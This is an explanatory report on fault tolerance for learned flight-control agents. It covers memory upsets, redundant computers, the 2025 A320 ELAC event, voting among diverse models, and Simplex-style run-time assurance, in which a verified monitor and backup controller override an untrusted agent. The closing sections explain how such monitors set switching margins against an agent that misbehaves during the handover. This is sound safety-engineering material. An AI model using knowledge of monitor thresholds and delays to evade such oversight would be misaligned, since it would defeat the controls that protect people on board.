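Error-correcting memory adds check bits to each group of data bits. Each check bit records whether a particular subset of the data contains an odd or even number of ones. If a single bit flips, the combination of checks that fail identifies it, so the memory can flip it back. A common design adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits. It can correct any single flip in a group and detect, but not correct, any two. The computer should therefore regularly read through its memory and correct single errors before a second occurs in the same group.

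In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), an engineer who helped write aviation's main software standard, points out that error-correcting memory doesn't cover upsets in the processor's registers and cache, the small, fast stores that hold data during a calculation. Daniels adds that satellites often use radiation-hardened chips but airliners don't, because these chips are larger, heavier and slower and use more power.

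A checksum is a short number calculated from a block of data. The developer calculates it once from the finished network's weights, and the flight computer recalculates it at intervals. If the results differ, the computer reloads the weights from permanent storage. This suits a policy that no longer learns, because its weights should never change. Activations change on every cycle, so they have no fixed checksum to match. With one check per second, a corrupted weight can influence about fifty actions before the computer detects it.

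Software can also keep three copies of a critical value and restore a damaged copy from the other two. The landing-gear software of the Airbus A380, which Daniels worked on, did this for all critical data as a second defence behind redundant computers. One copy was stored with every bit inverted, so if a fault set all three locations to zero, for example, that copy would no longer be the inverse of the others. Tripling a few hundred values takes little memory or computation, but tripling a network's weights takes three times the memory and adds comparisons for every weight.

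Some upsets stop the program instead of changing its data. A watchdog timer is a separate circuit that resets the computer when the software stops sending it a regular signal. The program then restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. It can reload a fixed network from permanent storage, but it must recover the position estimate and any memory of earlier inputs from the checkpoint. At a speed of 60 metres per second, a position estimate saved one second ago is 60 metres behind the aircraft's true position, so the software has to update the estimate before the policy acts on it. A checkpoint is useless if the computer saved it after the fault had corrupted the state.

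### Range limits on weights and activations

Range limits target the bit flips that do the most harm, whereas error correction and triple copies treat all bits alike. After training, Wan and colleagues recorded the smallest and largest weight in each layer and widened that range by 10%. During operation, the computer skips any calculation that involves a weight outside the range. Since most weights are close to zero, leaving one out usually does less damage than using a huge false value.

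Suppose a layer's weights run from −0.8 to 0.7, which gives limits of −0.88 and 0.77. The check catches a bit flip that turns 0.25 into 8.25, but misses a flip in the first fraction bit that turns 0.25 into 0.75, because 0.75 is within the limits. Even after catching an error, the check does not restore the original weight, so the aircraft flies with a slightly different policy from the one its developers tested. A similar limit on activations can catch errors that arise during the calculation, even when the stored weights are correct.

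When the weights contained errors, this method doubled the success rate on the grid and lengthened the drone's flights by 39%, while adding less than 3% to the running time. The 2022 study applied it to policies that several agents had trained together and found improvements of 3.3 times on the grid and 1.4 times for the drones.

In that study, twelve grid agents or four drones trained separately and sent their weights to a server, which averaged them and sent the results back. As training continues, each of the $n$ agents comes to contribute a share of $1/n$ to the average. With four drones, an error of 8 in one drone's weight then becomes an error of 2 in all four drones. An error in the server reaches every drone at full size, and the tests confirmed that server faults did more damage.

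Wan and colleagues saved checkpoints on the server. The system reloaded one when the scores of more than half the agents fell by over 25% and stayed low for 50 practice runs on the grid or 200 for the drones. The success rate on the grid stayed above 96%, and the drones flew more than 712 metres on average before a collision. The method protects only training, because an aircraft in service cannot make 50 bad flights before a fault is detected.

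*BERRY* (2023), by some of the same researchers, instead exposed policies to bit errors during training so that they would tolerate low-voltage memory. The aim was to save energy as well as survive faults.

The fault rates in these experiments make them better evidence about low-voltage chips than about cosmic rays. The 2021 study's test of permanent faults in the drone corrupted one bit in 1,000. In a 10-megabyte network, that would be 80,000 wrong bits, while a typical cosmic-ray upset flips one or a few. The experiments also left out faults in the control logic that schedules the calculations, and range limits on weights would not catch those. Finally, a relative improvement, such as the drone flying 39% further before it crashes, doesn't give a failure rate. The results therefore support range limits as a low-overhead addition to redundant computers, not as a replacement for them.

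### Two computers or three

Running the calculation on more than one computer protects against faults in processors as well as memory. In a command/monitor pair, two processors each calculate the command. One sends its result to the actuator, and the other compares the two results. If the results differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the pair disconnects itself. As with two sensors, the comparison can't show which processor is wrong, so a single pair is only fail-safe. A second pair on standby makes the function fail-operational.

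If an elevator moves at 20 degrees per second and the monitor waits a tenth of a second before handing control to the standby pair, the elevator can move two degrees in the wrong direction. The standby pair must start from the elevator's actual position, or the handover itself may cause a jolt.

Triple modular redundancy avoids the handover because the voter can outvote a bad computer at once. Let $p$ be the probability that one computer fails during an hour. Assume that the three fail independently and that the voter never fails. There are three ways for exactly two computers to fail while the other works, each with probability $p^2(1-p)$, and all three fail with probability $p^3$. The system loses its majority in any of these cases:

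$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

With $p = 10^{-4}$, the first term is $3 \times 10^{-8}$ and the second is $2 \times 10^{-12}$, so $P$ is about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. This is about 3,300 times lower than for one computer, but 30 times the target of $10^{-9}$ for catastrophic failures in large airliners.

Repair can close this gap when the faults are temporary. Suppose each computer suffers upsets at a rate $\lambda$ of $10^{-4}$ per hour and the system restores it within a time $\tau$ of one second. A first upset occurs somewhere at a rate of $3\lambda$, and one of the other two computers must then fail within the same second, which has probability $2\lambda\tau$. The combined rate is

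$$6\lambda^2\tau = 6 \times 10^{-8} \times \tfrac{1}{3600} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-11} \text{ per hour}.$$

An unnoticed fault makes three voting computers riskier than one. If one computer has already failed at take-off, the failure of either of the other two leaves no majority. The probability of this is about $2p$, or $2 \times 10^{-4}$, which is twice the risk of flying with a single computer.

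A voter that fails with probability $10^{-7}$ per hour raises the system's total failure probability from $3 \times 10^{-8}$ to about $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, so most of the risk comes from the voter. The assumption that the redundant channels fail independently is less likely to hold than the assumption that the voter never fails, because several channels can fail together from a single cause (a common-cause failure).

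Extra computers also add weight and use power. The extra load slows a drone, which shortens the distance it can safely cover. Using a performance model rather than flights, Wan and colleagues estimated in 2022 that triple redundancy would cut that distance by 9.3% on a simulated AirSim drone and by 87.8% on the small DJI Spark, compared with range checks. A design that suits an airliner may therefore be impractical on a very small drone.

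### Keeping replicas in agreement

A voter can identify a faulty computer only if the healthy ones produce matching outputs, so the computers need the same inputs. If each reads the sensors separately, small differences in timing and noise make their inputs differ slightly. With a conventional controller, this usually produces slightly different commands, and the voter can allow for them with a tolerance.

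A learned policy may be less tolerant of small differences between the inputs to redundant computers. For example, a drone might be flying straight at a pole with a network that scores "turn left" and "turn right" almost equally. If two computers receive slightly different images, one could choose left and the other right, even though both are working correctly. A voter that averaged their outputs would send the drone into the pole.

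To prevent this, the computers exchange their readings and agree on one set before they run the policy. The exchange can fail if a faulty unit sends different values to different computers. Each computer can relay what it received so that the others detect the conflict, but with ordinary messages, guaranteeing agreement when any one computer may fail in this way requires at least four computers.

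The computers must also calculate in comparable ways. Computer arithmetic rounds its results, so the order of additions can change the total. In 32-bit floating point, adding 10⁸, −10⁸ and 1 from left to right gives 1, but adding −10⁸ and 1 first gives a total of 0, because their sum rounds to −10⁸. Chips that run neural networks split long sums into parts, and two chips may combine the parts in different orders. Designers can require identical software, hardware and order of operations and compare results bit by bit, or they can accept differences within a tolerance. A tolerance allows dissimilar processors, but it has to be wider than normal rounding differences and narrower than any dangerous error.

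If a policy keeps a running summary of earlier inputs, small differences between the computers' versions can build up over a flight, so the computers have to synchronise their summaries. A computer that rejoins after a restart needs a current copy of the summary from the others. If a policy picks its actions partly at random, every computer has to use the same random numbers.

Agreement among the replicas is evidence that the hardware is working, but not that the policy made a good choice. If a network learned in training to follow a shadow instead of a runway centreline, three replicas running on fault-free hardware will all follow the shadow.

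### The Airbus A320 event of 30 October 2025

An apparent upset on an airliner in 2025 shows that a redundant flight-control system can still be vulnerable. The Airbus A320 has two Elevator Aileron Computers (ELACs), which help control pitch and roll. Their software has no learned components.

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark in smooth air and clear weather when its nose dropped without a command. According to a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record reproduced in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers, out of 124 people on board, suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed without further trouble.

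*Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to the other. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement. In a report to the FAA quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, JetBlue identified the second ELAC as the cause and said it had replaced the unit.

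SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an account by the Belgian space-weather centre, reports that Airbus tested possible explanations on a simulator with real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a radiation upset. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), traced the weakness to the ELAC B computer running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software on the same hardware was not affected, which suggests that a change in L104 had made the computer vulnerable.

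The alert called for airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. The work took about three hours per aircraft, and EASA and the FAA made it mandatory the same day. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that about 6,000 jets were affected, including about 1,000 older ones that needed new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide were still waiting for the change. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, but the agency expected only about 550 to need the change. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, keeps the ban on L104 in affected aircraft and accepts L103+ or approved later versions.

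Space-weather specialists doubt the solar part of Airbus's explanation. In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer call the reference to "intense" solar radiation puzzling, because levels on 30 October were normal for that altitude. SIDC considers a cosmic ray from beyond the solar system more likely. If normal radiation was enough to cause the fault, every flight with L104 had the weakness, and avoiding solar storms would not have removed it.

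Ryden and Dyer also compare the event to Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 that pitched down violently in 2008. One of its three air-data units sent false spikes in angle-of-attack data, and a limitation in the flight-control software let them trigger a nose-down command. The Australian investigators had too little evidence to determine whether a radiation upset had caused the spikes, so the similar symptoms are weak evidence of a shared cause.

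Airbus has not publicly explained why L104 was more vulnerable than L103+. The headline of FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes the update as protection against loss of control in flight. Thales, which makes the ELAC, told Reuters that it was not responsible for the software for the function in question, according to a message in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among system-safety engineers.

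Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software lacked protections such as triple copies of critical data. He acknowledges that this is conjecture. It would explain how one flipped bit could move an elevator despite the redundant computers, but no published finding confirms it. The NTSB has had the ELACs examined at Thales and lists their software design as a possible contributing factor. Its investigation was still open as of August 2026.

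## Voting among several learned models

Identical copies of a policy make the same mistakes, even when their hardware works correctly. To tolerate these mistakes, designers can run several models that learned the same task in different ways and combine their outputs. The idea comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to one specification and a voter compares the results. Combining models helps only to the extent that they make mistakes in different situations.

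### Making the models different

The easiest method is to train one network design several times from different random starting weights, which produces an ensemble. Its members learn from the same examples, so if those examples contain no wet runways, every member has the same gap. Training the members on separate data can help if the data sets have different gaps. Using different sensors helps in some conditions. For example, fog hides a runway from a camera but affects radar much less. Models from different developers may differ in all these ways, or they may depend on the same simulator and public images. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) also proposes mixing kinds of model, such as a neural network, a decision tree and a set of written rules.

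Every extra model needs its own computing power, training and testing. Designers can save computation by giving one network several output branches, or heads, that share its earlier layers, but an error in those layers can then affect every head.

### Combining choices and commands

When the models choose from a list such as "land", "go around" and "hold", the voter can take the majority. Three models may make three different choices, so the designer also has to specify a default.

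Majority voting is a poor rule when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose three models look for obstacles on a runway, and each independently misses 1% of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 1% of clear runways. If one detection is enough to trigger a go-around, the system misses one obstacle in a million but abandons 3% of safe landings. If two models must agree, both rates are 0.03%. If all three must agree, the system misses 3% of obstacles. Votes can also carry different weights, and *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) bases the weights on each model's confidence and reliability.

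Continuous commands are harder to combine. Averaging works if the models command bank angles of 9, 10 and 12 degrees, because these are all the same manoeuvre. It fails when the models choose different manoeuvres. For example, if one model steers a drone safely left around a pole and another steers it safely right, the average command flies it straight into the pole.

Taking the middle value does not always solve this. Suppose one model commands a level left turn, another a level right turn, and a third a straight climb over the pole. The middle values for turn and climb are both zero, so the voter commands straight and level flight into the pole, although none of the models did.

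A safer voter treats each command as a whole. It groups similar commands into manoeuvres, picks the group with the most votes and averages only within that group. It also has to keep its choice for a while, because if the winner alternates between "left" and "right" fifty times a second, the drone flies roughly straight ahead.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Advocates of N-version programming usually assumed that independently written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers gave everyone the same specification and told them not to discuss the work. After each program had passed 200 random tests,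 the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities.

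Several students made the same geometry mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent mathematically but not in a computer's limited precision.

One explanation Knight and Leveson offered for coincident failures is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. This alone can make models fail together, even if they share no flaw. Suppose 90% of landings are easy and 10% are hard, and each of three models fails on 0.1% of the easy ones and 9.1% of the hard ones. Each model's overall failure rate is then 1%. If the models fail independently within each group, at least two fail together on about 0.23% of landings, nearly eight times the 0.03% expected if they failed independently across all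 landings.

Knight and Leveson's result meant that calculations assuming independent failures could overstate the benefit of N-version programming. They cautioned that they had studied one small application and that their result did not make the technique useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. Many of the programs had made the same mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points. Voting still reduced the mean number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 across all possible groups of three. Much of that reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, without which the single-program mean would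 have been about 173.

### Correlated errors among neural networks

Most of the recent measurements of shared errors concern language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. Making each model more accurate may therefore reduce the diversity of errors that voting needs.

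A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the voter had no way to identify which one.

Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. The estimates from pairwise correlations were only 2.1% to 2.3%. No rule that selects one of the models' answers can succeed on such problems.

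For two models, the joint failure rate depends on their individual rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and on the correlation $\rho$ between their failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If both models fail on 1% of demands and $\rho$ is only 0.1, they fail together on 0.11% of demands, eleven times the rate for independent models.

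Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of language models judge whether claims were true, using simple classifiers to read the answers from the models' internal values. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. The models were wrong so often that much of the overlap in their errors was due to chance. With failure rates of 1%, almost all of the overlap would come from the correlation, and the same reduction in correlation would cut joint failures by about a quarter.

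Language models learn from much of the same text, so these figures do not apply directly to flight policies. Flight policies might share fewer errors if they were trained on separately collected flights, or more if they were trained in the same simulator. Developers would have to measure shared errors on the flying task itself.

### The cost of a shared cause

Reliability engineers often represent this problem with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction $\gamma$ of each learned model's failures comes from causes that make all the models fail at once, and that the rest are independent.

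Suppose three models each fail on 1% of demands and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause. The shared cause makes all three fail on 0.1% of demands. On the remaining demands, each model fails independently with probability

$$p_i = \frac{0.01 - 0.001}{1 - 0.001} \approx 0.009.$$

Applying the two-out-of-three formula for redundant computers to these failures gives

$$P = 0.001 + 0.999\,(3p_i^2 - 2p_i^3) \approx 0.00124.$$

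The vote therefore fails on about 0.12% of demands, compared with 0.03% if the models failed independently. About four fifths of these failures come from the shared cause, which adding more models would not remove.

The voter can fail too. If it fails on a fraction $\theta_V$ of demands, the system's failure probability is

$$P_{\text{sys}} = \theta_V + (1 - \theta_V)P,$$

which can never be lower than $\theta_V$. The table uses a voter that fails on 0.1% of demands.

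| Arrangement | Perfect voter | Voter fails on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, independent failures | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| Three models, a tenth of failures shared | 0.12% | 0.22% |
| Five models, a tenth of failures shared | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Three models, three tenths of failures shared | 0.31% | 0.41% |

For rare failures, $\gamma$ is almost equal to the correlation $\rho$, so the last row is close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured in language models.

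A voter for learned models is likely to be more complex than one that compares numbers from identical computers. It may have to match detected objects, group similar manoeuvres and handle missing answers, and each of these steps can contain a design mistake. Since the voter is a single point of failure, it needs at least as much assurance as the function it protects.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes redundancy effectiveness, the improvement from voting divided by the improvement expected if failures were independent. For three models that share a tenth of their failures and a perfect voter, this is about 90%, but the system still fails four times as often as the independent calculation predicts, so the remaining failure rate is more informative for safety.

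The requirement becomes severe at aviation's strictest target of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. Three policies that each make a disastrous choice once in 100,000 hours would meet this target if they failed independently and had a perfect voter. Shared causes could account for at most one in 14,000 of each policy's failures if the system is to still meet it. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, about half of all the faults they found occurred in two or more programs.

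### Three language models in triple redundancy

In November 2026, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (*More Agents, More Reliable?*) applied the shared-cause model to a working system outside aviation. Three language models read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the hazard codes for each substance. The voter kept every code that a majority of the models listed. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right codes.

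The researchers submitted nine substances to each model ten times, for a total of 270 calls, and excluded three calls because of server errors. No model failed on the two substances with a single code. The table shows the failures on the other seven, along with the estimated range for the overall failure probability if 80% of demands involve several codes.

| Configuration | Failures, several codes | Estimated failure probability |
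|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

Voting performed much better than the two weaker models but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. Voting is therefore most useful when a designer can't tell in advance which model is best. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend comparing a redundant system with its best member, not with the average.

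The vote failed only once, because of its fallback rule. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the rule required the two remaining models to agree, and one of them left out a code.

The researchers also calculated the system's failure probability from the individual models' results. The estimate was 3.6–6.2% with a voter that fails on 0.1% of demands. Raising the voter's failure rate to 5% increased the estimate to 8.3–10.8%, which removed most of the advantage over Gemini. Changing the shared-cause fraction had little effect, because the fraction is a share of the best model's failures, and that model, GPT-5-mini, had none.

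Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not choose the nine substances at random and that ten runs on one substance are not ten independent tests. When they counted each substance only once, they could not distinguish the vote's performance from the best model's. The hazard codes are public, so the models may have memorized some of them in training. They also took the vote's results from the same runs as the individual results, so the match between the vote's results and the calculation is a consistency check, not a successful prediction.

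### Tests in driving and flight simulators

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested diverse models on 2,000 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. They scored each system with mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed, false and badly placed detections. The best single model scored 0.588. A vote that kept objects detected by at least half of the models scored 0.560 with three models, 0.609 with four and 0.559 with five. The fifth model was the weakest, and adding it also raised the number of votes required from two to three.

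The choice of models mattered more than their number. Two versions of the YOLO detector were both wrong on about 14.5% of objects, while YOLO and FCOS, a detector of a different design, were both wrong on 7.8%. Feeding one network from up to five cameras, placed as much as 60 centimetres to either side of the central one, lowered the voted score from 0.522 to 0.374. This probably understates the value of extra cameras, because the researchers scored every view against the objects visible from the centre.

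Evidence from flight is more limited. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) flew six versions of a drone policy separately through the same 180 simulated forest missions. The results show how far the policies' failures overlapped, although the study did not test voting. Without a safety filter, the best policy completed 38 missions and another completed 28. Both succeeded on 12 missions, whereas about 6 would be expected if their successes were independent. Both failed on 126, so even a perfect selector between the two could have completed only 54 missions, or 30%. The two policies shared an image encoder and much of their training data, so their diversity was fairly weak.

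### Disagreement as a warning signal

Even if a voter can't tell which model is right, it can measure how much the models disagree. For commands $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with average $\bar{a}$, a common measure is

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert a_i - \bar{a} \rVert^2}.$$

If three models output bank angles of 9, 10 and 11 degrees, the standard deviation $d$ of their outputs is 0.8 degrees, while outputs of 10, 10 and −20 degrees give a $d$ of 14 degrees. The system raises an alarm when $d$ exceeds a threshold. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) lists comparing model outputs among the ways to detect out-of-distribution inputs in aviation.

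Disagreement among models can be least reliable as a sign of error in conditions unlike their training, when a warning is most important. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) examines five networks that predict the results of a robot's actions and differ only in their random starting points. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 under conditions close to their training, but only 0.027, or practically zero, away from those conditions.

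Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a possible reason in simulations of a robot pushing a block. When they made the floor slippery, the error in the predicted position of the block rose to 2.8 times its normal level, but disagreement among three predictors fell by about a quarter. A harmless change in lighting raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The predictors made little use of how the block had responded to earlier pushes, so their predictions did not reflect the slippery floor. The difference between each prediction and the next observation roughly doubled, which made it a better warning sign than disagreement. This kind of residual check can also expose a faulty sensor, but it gives a warning only after the unexpected behavior has begun.

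Lee's drone had a similar safeguard. Five heads predicted how the network's internal description of the scene would change, and the drone braked if their predictions differed too much. In traced flights without the safety filter, this safeguard was inactive during the last second before each of the 27 crashes. The heads shared one encoder, and they could also agree on a prediction that took the drone into a tree.

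*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) examined a broader warning sign, hesitation in a drone's path planning, which reviewers labelled by hand. Up to 74% of uncertain decisions soon led to an unsafe state, but 11% to 36% of unsafe states occurred in flights with no significant uncertainty. Disagreement and hesitation can therefore justify extra caution, but their absence is weak evidence of safety.

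A system that detects disagreement among its models also needs a safe way to respond. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's control system for slats and flaps, the movable wing surfaces that add lift at low speed. Two different programs run on separate processors, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much for too long. Disconnecting is acceptable because the aircraft can land safely without the system. An agent that controls pitch can't simply disconnect, so its designers have to provide another controller, preferably one simple enough to verify.

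## Switching to a backup controller when the agent leaves safe limits

A learned agent that nobody can fully verify can still fly an aircraft safely if a simpler, verified controller can take over in time. The agent keeps control while the aircraft is in a state from which this backup controller could recover it, and a monitor switches to the backup before the aircraft leaves those states. This is the best-known form of run-time assurance, in which trusted components check an untrusted function during operation and override it when needed.

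### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and several colleagues developed this arrangement, known as Simplex, in the 1990s. They wanted control systems to stay dependable while their software changed. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes an architecture with this aim for industrial computers. A Simplex system has an untrusted high-performance controller, a verified backup controller, a monitor that watches the system's state, and a switch that connects one of the controllers to the actuators.

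*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they can't verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, and then check its output in one pass through the list. If the output is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

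A flight command is hard to check because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's Simplex architecture therefore checks the command's consequences, and executes it only if the backup controller could still stabilise the aircraft afterwards. A clumsy or wasteful command can pass this check because Simplex protects only safety and leaves performance to the agent.

According to Sha, the Boeing 777 applies the same idea to conventional software. Boeing wrote the normal controller specifically for the 777 and based the secondary one on the 747's control laws, which were simpler and had been in use for over 25 years. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary controller can stabilise.

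The guarantee holds only if faults in the complex software can't corrupt the backup or the switching software, and the backup always runs on time and works correctly despite every fault the design accounts for. A learned agent therefore needs its own processor or a strictly separated share of one. Otherwise it could overload a shared processor and delay the backup when the aircraft needs it.

*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) uses checks during operation, so the backup does not need to be verified in advance. Before accepting a command from the agent, such a system can predict the path the backup would fly afterwards. It accepts the command only if that path is safe, and otherwise follows the last path that passed the check. A complex planner can therefore serve as the backup, but the onboard computer must make its predictions quickly and with an accurate model of the aircraft.

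### The recoverable set and the switching margin

An aircraft can be undamaged and above the ground but already beyond rescue. For example, if it is 30 metres up and descending at 50 metres per second, the backup may not have enough height left to pull up. The recoverable set contains only the states from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe from then on. In the notation used earlier for the decision cycle, let $S$ be the set of safe states, $\pi_b$ the backup controller and $W$ the range of disturbances that the design allows for. The recoverable set is

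$$R = \{x_0 : x_t \in S \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \text{ if } u_t = \pi_b(x_t), \text{ for every sequence } w_t \in W\}.$$

The monitor can't wait until the aircraft reaches the edge of $R$, because the agent is still flying while the system detects the problem and switches. Let $\tau$ be this delay and $\text{Reach}_\tau(x)$ the set of all states that the aircraft could reach within it under the agent's commands. The agent may keep control only while

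$$\text{Reach}_\tau(x) \subseteq R.$$

Suppose an aircraft is descending at $v$ = 50 m/s towards a floor, a height that it must not go below. The backup pulls up with a net upward acceleration of $a$ = 20 m/s², and detection plus switching takes $\tau$ = 0.5 s. With $e$ as an allowance for sensor error, the monitor must switch at a height above the floor of at least

$$h = \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\tau + e = 62.5 + 25 + e = 87.5 \text{ m} + e.$$

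The edge of the recoverable set is at 62.5 metres. If the monitor triggered the switch only at that point, the delay would leave only 37.5 metres for the pull-up, and the aircraft would pass through the floor at $\sqrt{50^2 - 2 \times 20 \times 37.5}$, or about 32 m/s.

The table shows how the required height changes if one assumption changes, leaving out sensor error.

| Change | Height lost in the delay | Height lost in the pull-up | Switching height |
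|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 m | 62.5 m | 87.5 m |
| Delay of 1 s | 50 m | 62.5 m | 112.5 m |
| Pull-up of 15 m/s² | 25 m | 83.3 m | 108.3 m |
| Descent at 60 m/s | 30 m | 90 m | 120 m |
| Agent accelerates downwards at 10 m/s² during the delay | 26.3 m | 75.6 m | 101.9 m |

The last row matters most for a learned agent. The original calculation assumes a constant descent rate during the delay, but a misbehaving agent may still be pushing the nose down. Sensor error can affect the measured descent rate as well as the measured height. If the aircraft is descending at 52 m/s while the sensor reads 50 m/s, it needs about 6 metres more height than the monitor calculates.

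For a real aircraft, the recoverable set also depends on airspeed, attitude, weight and wind, and usually has no simple formula. Engineers can approximate it before the flight, or the onboard computer can repeatedly predict the backup's manoeuvre during it. Omitting some recoverable states from the approximation causes needless switching, but including unrecoverable states can cause a crash.

Damage to the aircraft can also shrink the true safe set while the stored approximation stays the same. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses this by adding an uncertainty monitor to the usual check on the aircraft's limits. Its backup controller is designed to tolerate some physical failures as well as software failures.

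### Trusted and untrusted parts in ASTM F3269-21

ASTM International published a standard for this approach in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The current edition is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. ASTM wrote it with uncrewed aircraft in mind, but it may also apply to crewed aircraft and ground systems. The standard divides a run-time assurance system into the following parts.

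| Component | Job | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the normal job, such as flying the route | Unassured |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and supplies trustworthy data to the other assured parts | Assured |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects which function has control | Assured |
| Switch | Passes on the output of the selected function | Assured |
| Recovery function | Produces commands intended to keep the aircraft safe | Assured |

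A part is "assured" when there is enough evidence that it meets the required level of rigour. The complex function might be a learned agent, a commercial autopilot whose source code isn't available, or a person. A person can also serve as the recovery function.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who contributed to the standard's revision, explain that the monitor, switch and backup need the same design assurance level as the job that the complex function (here, the agent) performs. If that job requires level A, developers must meet the strictest requirements for all three parts, but these are simpler software than the agent. In return, developers should be able to update the agent after certification with few changes to the approval.

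The division between assured and unassured also applies to data. The assured parts may not use unassured data until the input manager has checked it, for example by analytical redundancy. The agent's commands are unassured data too, so while drafting the revision, the working group debated whether to send them through the input manager before the monitor and switch use them.

The standard distinguishes predefined bounds, which the aircraft must not cross, from the threshold at which the monitor acts. Crossing a predefined bound counts as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system. In the descent example, the floor is a predefined bound, and the monitor's threshold is at least 87.5 metres above it.

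ASTM also published the old and new texts together in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). In the 2017 text, the designer works out the gap between the bound and the threshold by adding up the time needed to process sensor data, decide and switch, start the recovery manoeuvre and complete it. The designer can then add a safety buffer.

Reliability engineers usually define coverage as the probability that a system detects a fault and handles it correctly. F3269-21 uses the word for the range of conditions in which the system has both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If the agent can fly in winds of 20 m/s but the backup can handle only 15 m/s, the agent may operate only in winds up to 15 m/s. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, developers must either add monitors and recovery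 functions for the uncovered conditions or prohibit operation in them.

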